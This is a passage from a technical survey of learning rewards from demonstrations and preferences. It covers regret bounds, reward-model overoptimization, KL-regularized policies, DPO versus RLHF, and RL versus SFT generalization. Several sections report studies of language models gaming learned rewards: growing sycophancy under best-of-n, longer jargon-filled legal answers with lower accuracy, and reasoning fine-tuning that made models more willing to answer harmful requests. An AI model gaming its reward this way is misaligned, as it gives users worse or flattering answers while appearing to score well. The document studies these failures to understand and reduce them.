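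*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two appear 49 per cent of the time each, and the third appears 2 per cent of the time. The learned reward mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative on typical data. But the rare output has the highest learned reward, mostly because of the irrelevant feature, so strong optimization selects it. A policy that always produces this output has a C of 50.

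The derivation allows the source and target dynamics to differ. An analyst who knows the target dynamics can compute C for a planned policy and see which states and actions make it large. Estimating ε is harder because it requires some direct information about true rewards, such as ratings. Demonstrations alone are not enough, since potential shaping can change the reward a great deal without changing any choice.

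The planner's policy has an estimated return at least as high as the best policy's, so its regret is at most the amount by which the estimate overstates the planner's return plus the amount by which it understates the best policy's return. If the demonstrator was nearly optimal and the environment hasn't changed, the data cover the best policy well, and most of the risk comes from states that the planner visits but the demonstrator didn't.

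### Accurate rewards that lead to high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which the bound above helps explain. If the data include every state and action at least occasionally, C has an upper limit, and a small enough ε guarantees low regret. But for any fixed ε above zero, some data distributions allow the learned reward to badly overrate a few states and actions that the data rarely include.

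Most measurements of this problem come from language models. There, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that scores answers and usually learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Optimizing this reward carries the same risk as optimizing one learned from demonstrations.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs it puts in the right order, predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on data in which they had reversed different shares of the comparisons. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as estimates of it. They then optimized a language model against each estimate and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward the language model achieved.

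The rank correlation between accuracy and this gain was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but estimates with similar accuracy often led to quite different regret.

The choice of answers to compare in the test also mattered. The most informative pairs set a highly ranked answer against a middling one for reinforcement learning, and a middling answer against a poor one for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimizes harder and so ends up among the highly ranked answers, where errors in the estimate matter most. That fits the coverage bound, in which only errors at places the new policy visits can affect its return.

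Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at the first level can improve true reward much more slowly than one at the second, even if the first is more accurate. The slower model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently produces, so the training signal is weak.

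### How true reward changes under optimization

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure what happens as optimization continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They labeled comparisons with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels, then optimized language models against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

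The true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. This pattern is called overoptimization. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The true reward gained was close to

d(α − ηd) for best-of-n, and d(α − η log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and η depend on things like the size of the reward model. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2η and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the decline milder.

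Gao and colleagues note that evenly distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because under their rule for normally distributed errors the true reward always rises with the estimate. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

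The best recent measurements concern how much data it takes to support a given amount of optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they contain no information about any other answer. Even with perfect use of the data, then, nobody can do better than pick the best of those 2M. There is also a limit from the optimization side, because a policy whose divergence from the original is K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Together these give

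gain ≤ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M))

in standard deviations of quality. The formula is simplest when every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt, and otherwise M is replaced by a fraction of itself.

The returns to data diminish very quickly under this formula. Doubling the limit that the data impose requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula also shows how far to optimize. K should grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n, this means the number of candidate answers should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

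Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward models, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges, so neither study measures errors in human judgements.

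Training on a learned reward can lower accuracy without first raising it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model for legal reasoning, and the model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 per cent while the learned reward rose.

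An error in a learned reward can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score makes the reward inaccurate but leaves every ranking unchanged. The effect of optimizing a learned reward depends on which behaviour the error favours.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested this directly for sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. The researchers first measured whether the reward model tended to score agreement above correction on each prompt. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less on those where it favored correction.

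Correcting one known error may not be enough to prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that optimize a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model. These methods also overoptimized, and correcting for answer length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

### Policies between copying and optimizing

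If nobody knows where the errors in a reward are, one safeguard is to stay close to the demonstrator. Suppose a planner maximizes the average learned reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from the demonstrator's policy π. The argument that gave the softmax rule then gives the solution for a single decision:

new probability of a ∝ π(a) exp(r(a)/τ)

When τ is infinite, the learned reward has no effect and the planner matches the clone. As τ approaches zero, the planner always takes the action with the highest learned reward. Intermediate values shift the clone's behavior toward actions with higher learned reward. Aouad and colleagues also tested this rule in place of best-of-n and found the same relationship between data and true reward.

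The table applies the rule to the delayed-prize example once both prizes are available immediately. The smaller prize is worth 1 under both rewards, but the larger is worth 0.69 under the wrong reward and 4 under the correct one.

| τ | Average prize with the wrong reward | Average prize with the correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the clone) | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 3.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 4.00 |
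| 0 (the full optimizer) | 1.00 | 4.00 |

At τ = 1, optimizing the correct reward gains 1.64 units over the clone, while optimizing the wrong one loses only 0.21. Under the wrong reward, the smaller prize is worth only 0.31 units more than the larger one, so the policy barely changes. Under the correct reward, the larger prize is worth 3 units more, so the policy changes a great deal. A full optimizer would choose the higher-valued prize however small the difference.

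Suppose the analyst's method produces the correct reward with some probability and this wrong one otherwise. Using τ = 1 gives a better average result than either the clone or the full optimizer if that probability is between about 11 and 80 per cent. The clone is best below that range, and full optimization is best above it. The range would be narrower if the wrong reward favoured the smaller prize more strongly.

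For a sequence of decisions, the planner can add r(s,a)/τ to log π(a|s), the reward for which soft-optimal planning reproduces the clone, and make soft-optimal plans with the sum. Making a soft-optimal planner more random has a different effect. As Rawat and Rust note, a very large entropy bonus makes the planner choose uniformly among actions, so a car would turn at random at every junction, which is no safer than following a doubtful reward.

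Small departures also multiply over a long trip. If a planner makes each of 100 turns on a route 1.1 times as likely as the demonstrator does, it makes the whole route about 13,800 times as likely. A limit on each decision can therefore allow a large C, so a limit on the whole trip is safer.

Even the divergence for a whole answer or trip is an imperfect measure. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty on divergence worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward achieved at a given divergence from the original policy, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

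Staying close to the demonstrator also preserves the demonstrator's mistakes, and it rules out actions that the demonstrator never took, such as driving over a newly built bridge. When the dynamics change, it preserves habits that may no longer make sense. At the fork whose roads swap destinations, the clone still mostly goes left, while a planner that uses the towns-only reward with τ = 1 goes left half the time. The average loss per trip depends on what the traveller really cares about:

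| Policy after the swap | Traveller cares only about the towns | Traveller cares only about the roads |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Towns-only reward, τ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Towns-only reward, τ = 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The compromise avoids the largest losses, but it is never the best of the three.

### Adding a reward to imitation in driving

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a compromise can work in practice. The researchers trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their objective added an imitation term, the log-probability of the recorded actions, to a reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and staying on the road. They wrote this reward by hand rather than inferring it from the drivers, so the study is evidence about combining imitation with optimization but does not test inverse reinforcement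 learning.

They compared this combination with behavioural cloning, with reinforcement learning on the reward alone, and with an adversarial imitation method that could train in the simulator. A ten-second scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The table shows the results for policies trained on the 10 per cent of scenes that a separate model rated most difficult. Progress is the distance travelled along the route, relative to the recorded driver's distance.

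| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than the best imitation method. Across all scenes, adversarial imitation had a slightly lower failure rate than the combination, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. Demonstrations cover ordinary driving well, so a reward can add less there.

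The last column shows the effect of an incomplete reward. The reward had no term for progress, and the policy that optimized it alone covered only 71 per cent of the recorded distance. Imitation recovered much, but not all, of the missing progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car travelled considerably further without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the results worse.

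The simulator also limits what the study can show. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the learned policy. In 15 of 40 sampled failures by the combined policy, the car had departed from the recording and a replayed vehicle ran into it, compared with 6 of 40 for adversarial imitation. Some of the combined policy's failures may therefore come from the simulator, since real drivers might have braked.

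### Planning when several rewards remain possible

Another remedy, pessimism, does not require the planner to copy anyone. The planner lowers each estimate according to its uncertainty. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar routes, subtracting two standard deviations of error lowers the best familiar estimate from 0.3 to 0.1 and the best unfamiliar one from 1.5 to −0.5. The planner then stays on a familiar route and loses nothing. But if one of the unfamiliar routes were really worth 1.5, its adjusted estimate would also be about −0.5, and the planner would probably reject it.

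*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a planner penalized for entering regions with little data does nearly as well as any policy that also stays near the data. The possible shortfall includes twice the reward error divided by 1 − β. The guarantee does not cover comparisons with a better policy that moves away from the data.

Pessimism works only if the uncertainty estimates are good. A common method is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty, but this misses any mistake they share. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that groups of reward models reduce overoptimization in language models without eliminating it.

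A planner can instead work with the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide methods by how they handle the ambiguity. Many choose one fitting reward arbitrarily and plan as if it were true. Some choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across the fitting rewards, and others minimize the average regret.

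In the fork example, suppose that only the roads-only and towns-only rewards remain plausible after the swap. A method that picks one of them loses 0 units per trip if it picks the true reward and 2 if it doesn't. Going left half the time minimizes the worst-case expected loss, which is 1 unit per trip whichever reward is true. If the analyst thinks the towns-only reward has a 60 per cent chance of being true, going right every time minimizes the expected loss, at 0.8 units per trip. Going left half the time loses only 0.2 units more per trip in that case, but 0.8 units more if the analyst is 90 per cent confident.

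Minimizing the average loss is also easy to compute. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return across many rewards equals its return under the average reward, and the planner has to solve only one problem. The analyst still has to choose how to weight the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely can favour some policies before anyone has seen a demonstration, and they propose weights that avoid this. Worst-case planning also needs limits on the rewards, because without them the set of rewards that fit the data is unbounded and every policy has an infinite worst-case loss.

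In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues apply similar reasoning to rewards that people write by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in the setting the designer had in mind. The key assumption, as stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment.

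Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a self-driving car in a city where every road is lit. The reward has no penalty for unlit roads, but a penalty of 5 or 50 would have produced exactly the same driving there. When the car reaches the mountains, the right penalty could therefore still be 0, 5 or 50. A planner that assumes it is 0 may take the unlit pass, while a cautious planner takes the longer, lit road. The same uncertainty applies to a reward inferred from commuters who never had a reason to use the pass.

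*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously with a sample of possible rewards. The planner can maximize the lowest reward in the sample, either for each state or for a whole trip. It can also compare each state with a familiar baseline. All of these methods steer the planner away from anything new. A newly built bridge with an unfamiliar surface would look as risky as the unlit pass, even if drivers would like it.

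### Collecting data where the planner goes

Staying close to the demonstrator and planning pessimistically both keep the machine away from places where its reward is poorly known. Collecting more data from those places can make such caution unnecessary. If half of a new data set comes from following the plan, C for that plan is at most 2, because each state-action pair appears in the data at least half as often as it does under the plan. With an average error of 0.01 and β = 0.99, the estimated return is within 2 units of the true return.

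The guarantee covers only that plan. Once the analyst has updated the reward, the planner may find another overrated place, so the process has to be repeated. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning under some simplifying assumptions. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final true reward rises by

η · d · log k

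compared with a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The formula must fail for very large k, and new rounds don't reduce the part of the error that comes from ordinary noise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

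Collecting data in this way can be dangerous if the machine has to visit the places where the reward is in doubt. A simulator avoids the danger but only shows what would happen, so someone still has to judge how good the outcome is. For a car, it may be enough to show the commuter the planned route before setting out. A commuter who dreads the unlit pass would object the first time it appeared on the map, and the analyst would learn that the reward is missing a term without anyone driving over the mountain.

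## The same choice in training language models

A language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible token a probability. Developers who want better answers have the same two options as the engineer with a year of commuter trips.

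In supervised fine-tuning, they collect good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. This is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a reward model to the choices, and optimize the language model against it. The usual model of those choices, due to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

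probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

This is the softmax rule for two options with σ = 1, so the reward model is a structural estimate of what the judges want from an answer. The judges are the demonstrators here, although they compare answers instead of writing them as the machine does, and someone can pick the better of two summaries without being able to write either.

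### Text only grows

The parallel is weakest in the dynamics. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can only add tokens to the end of a text. Every action therefore has one known outcome, which changes in the environment can't alter. Comparisons of whole answers determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't affect which plan is best because the model doesn't choose its prompts. Transfer here mostly means handling new prompts and tasks that the data doesn't cover.

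Append-only text also weakens an older argument for reward learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the point that a clone's loss can grow with the square of the trip's length. But supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic loss, for which Foster and colleagues found much slower growth. Swamy and colleagues add that practice normally helps a learner recover from mistakes, and a language model cannot delete a wrong token. (A model that reasons at length can still correct itself further on.)

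Agents that use tools are different because their environment responds to their actions, and its responses can change. After a website is redesigned, for example, the same click may lead somewhere else. The earlier results about new dynamics then apply in full, but most experiments so far involve written answers to fixed prompts.

### A reward written as a policy

RLHF normally uses the compromise between copying and optimizing from the previous section. The new policy π has to stay close to a reference policy π_ref, the model before this stage of training, and τ again sets how close. For a prompt x, the best policy is

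π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = τ log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two of them. The Bradley–Terry formula then contains only policies, and developers can fit π to the comparisons directly. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The scaled log-ratio is called the implicit reward, and the output of a separately trained reward model is an explicit reward.

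Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. With τ = 0.5, DPO trains the model until its odds of writing A rather than B are e² (about 7.4) times what they were.

The implicit reward resembles log π, the reward that reduces planning to cloning, in that a given policy is already optimal for each. But log π is high for whatever the demonstrator often does, whereas the implicit reward is high for answers that have become more probable than they were under π_ref. The implicit reward also uses information about rejected answers, which demonstrations don't contain.

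At the level of single tokens, the implicit reward includes the value of what is likely to follow, just as log π does. Over a whole answer these values cancel, leaving the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This causes no problem as long as each step only appends text. But for an agent whose tools change, the token-level rewards would still include expectations about the old tools. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model to use in further training.

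DPO's derivation assumes that the language model can represent every possible policy, which no real network can. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) illustrate a possible consequence with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Their policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

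Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. DPO raises θ to fit them, which also makes the second answer, the best one, less probable. With τ = 1, θ ends up near 1, the best answer's probability falls from 33 to 9 per cent, and the average reward falls to 1.85. Given enough data, a reward model with a separate parameter for each answer would learn all three rewards. Optimizing the same one-parameter policy against that model moves θ to about −1 and raises the average reward to 2.42.

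The advantage can also go the other way. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both models are too limited, either method can do better. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, RLHF did better when the researchers froze half of the language model's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model.

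### Implicit and explicit rewards on new data

In principle an implicit reward could be as accurate as an explicit one. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this by training both kinds on the same comparisons and measuring how well each predicted which answer in a new pair people had preferred. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training source. On pairs from other sources, the explicit reward was more accurate in more than 90 per cent of the tests, though the margins were modest. The implicit reward was 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent less at worst.

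The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to rank new answers from a language model and then trained the model on the rankings. Before this training, the model beat GPT-4's answers 10.1 per cent of the time. After two rounds, its win rate was 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward and 11.1 per cent with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on what changes between training and testing. They trained six language models of up to 8 billion parameters, once as each kind of reward model. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

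| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

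The explicit reward was much more accurate on new wording. Razin and colleagues trace this to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal summary of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one phrasing more probable can make another phrasing of the same thought less probable. In a controlled test, models were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. On paraphrased answers, the explicit rewards were always right and the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time.

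But the third row is closest to what an economist would mean by new conditions, since both the prompts and the kind of task are new. The implicit reward was ahead by ten points there, for reasons Razin and colleagues leave to future work. So a separately estimated reward doesn't transfer better in general, at least when "separately estimated" only means that the network has a different final layer.

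### The simpler-reward hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues ask why the two-stage approach should ever help. A reward model may lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any, and the answers a language model later samples contain no new human judgements.

Under some conditions, the two routes provably give the same policy. The first result assumes that there is no reference policy and that the rewards the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies the language model can represent. Fitting a reward then selects log π, where π is the policy that best explains the comparisons. Soft-optimal planning with log π returns π, which direct fitting would also have found. A similar result holds with a reference policy under further assumptions. Both results require perfect optimization.

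In practice they found a large gap between the two routes. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons of summaries. For the direct route, they trained a language model on the comparisons with DPO. For the two-stage route, they trained a reward model from the same starting network on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 fresh summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whatever share of the comparisons they used. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh summaries barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples just make the optimization easier.

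Their explanation is that the reward is simpler than the best policy for it. In a maze, for example, one can learn the reward by seeing that trips that reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, but learning the policy requires evidence about which way to turn in every cell. If training finds simple functions more easily than complicated ones, fitting a reward first limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies.

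Swamy and colleagues tested this in three ways. They first used reward models much smaller than the language model to pick the best of several summaries. These did nearly as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task. They then shortened the summaries to two words, so that writing one was hardly more complicated than judging one, and the two-stage route gained at most about one point. Finally, they replaced the human judgements with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person, and the gain disappeared. A reward model for this score has to encode the reference, and any model that encodes the reference can write it out.

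All three results fit the hypothesis, but the last two have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement by any method. The ROUGE-L reward model did not have access to the reference summaries for new posts, so it may have learned too little to be useful. Razin and colleagues also found a case where the difficulty of writing correct answers did not hurt an implicit reward. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, although the underlying model could not produce any correct routes. Training only had to make correct routes somewhat more probable than before, even if the rise was from one in a billion to three in a billion. So the difficulty of writing correct answers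 does not explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately, though Razin and colleagues accept that it may still explain why models trained with DPO perform worse.

Shi and colleagues offer theoretical support from a task with two-token answers. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the error of the best reward estimator shrinks like (k log d)/n, whereas DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d/n in large samples. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. DPO does not benefit from the sparsity because its policy must also represent how good each first token is given everything that could follow, which depends on all the features. For a reward estimator that is practical to compute, the guaranteed error shrinks only like 1/√n.

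The hypothesis is a modern version of Ng and Russell's claim that rewards are succinct. Swamy and colleagues observe that the original argument assumes there are far fewer possible rewards than possible policies. That isn't true when the reward model is as large as the language model, so the claim has to be about which functions a network learns easily.

It is also a claim about learning from limited data, unlike Lucas's. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between the routes to vanish with unlimited comparisons, whereas Lucas's objection to reduced forms holds however much data there is. A simpler reward may well transfer better too, but better summaries of the same kind of Reddit post are not evidence of that. Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage will be larger for agents that have to plan over many steps, but they did not test this.

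### Rewards computed by a checker

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes better than imitation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). A program can check the answers in both of the paper's tasks, so the reward doesn't have to be inferred. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the numbers on four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows directions through city streets. Chu, Zhai and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some initial fine-tuning, and gave further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same amount of compute.

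The researchers then tested the models under changed rules. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigator chose among compass directions in training but had to use "left" or "right" in the test. Each prompt included the rule. The researchers also changed the visual conditions, testing with cards of the other colour and, after training in New York, with cities around the world. The table gives the percentage correct under the changed conditions. For the new direction words, this is the percentage of single steps that were correct.

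| Task and change | Before further training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

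In every row, fine-tuning made the model worse and reinforcement learning made it better. But reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the checker could not score the model's rambling answers. It also could not undo the damage from too much fine-tuning.

These differences, however large, are weak evidence for the economists' promise. The developers knew the reward and wrote it into the checker, so nobody estimated what any person wanted. When the rule changed, the model applied the policy it had learned under the old rule instead of planning again. In economic terms, both methods produced a reduced form, and the one trained by reinforcement learning responded better to a change in its inputs. The cloned policy had been trained on only one rule, like a clone at the fork whose records contain only one value of p.

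Later work found that imitation generalizes much better with different data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, performance outside maths had improved little or fallen, as in earlier studies. After eight passes, accuracy rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on a coding test. Even fine-tuning the base model on solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, raised these scores to 53.0 and 43.8 per cent.

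The quality of the solutions mattered as much as their number. Training on a set of lower-quality maths solutions cut the coding score to 20.4 per cent. Weaker models gained little from the good solutions and mostly learned to write at length. The habit of working through a problem transferred beyond maths, but the training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, which they justified in their reasoning.

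In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-7B on maths and testing it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem raised it less. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. When the model was fine-tuned on as many attempts, about 138,000 in all, it did as well as with reinforcement learning, even though about 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers. It did better still when fine-tuned on a mixture of 90 per cent attempts from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model.

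Their explanation is that the larger data sets cover more of the rarely used ways to solve a problem, some of which turn out to be useful elsewhere. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes the gap in vision-language models to data, and tries to close it by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

The best demonstrations in Hou and colleagues' study came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so imitation matched optimization partly by copying what optimization had produced. Some of the original gap may also be due to how the answers were marked. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1 per cent. This is far below what random guessing would score, which suggests that the marking program could not read many of the model's answers.

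Reinforcement learning still does better in some matched comparisons. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained models to find the best explanation for a set of facts. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on all the held-out tasks for one model and on 9 of 11 for another. The fine-tuning data were fixed, artificially generated chains of reasoning. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that more varied demonstrations would narrow the gap, but they might not close it.

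### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Many tasks have good examples to learn from but no checker and no comparisons between answers. Several groups now infer a reward from the examples, which is inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the adversarial method AIRL to written reasoning. On tests of school maths, general knowledge and medicine, training on the inferred reward beat supervised fine-tuning in most settings. The reward also has two uses that a cloned policy doesn't directly provide. Using it to choose among several answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points, and using it to find the step where an argument went wrong was up to 86.1 per cent accurate.

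*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to recognize reference answers, and rewards the language model according to the judge's estimated probability that an answer is a reference answer. Training the judge and the model together reduces one cause of overoptimization, but Ni and colleagues' doubt about reusing rewards from adversarial training applies here too.

Telling demonstrations apart from the model's own answers is not enough to improve on cloning. Swamy and colleagues analysed SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as preferred to an answer the model has just written. They prove that a linear version of SPIN makes exactly the same changes to the model, on average, as supervised fine-tuning. Any advantage must come from something else, such as a restriction on the reward.

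Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, impose a strong restriction by making the reward depend on a small set of features of the whole answer. Optimizing this reward improved both a model without fine-tuning and one that was already fine-tuned. They could also adapt a single model to the preferences of different audiences. A developer can inspect such a reward and notice if, say, it favours length for its own sake, but the reward does not account for anything that the chosen features leave out.

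To test the economists' promise on a language model, researchers could infer a reward from an agent's demonstrations, change the agent's tools, and retrain it on the same reward. The fair comparison would be a model trained by imitation and then fine-tuned on a few demonstrations with the new tools.
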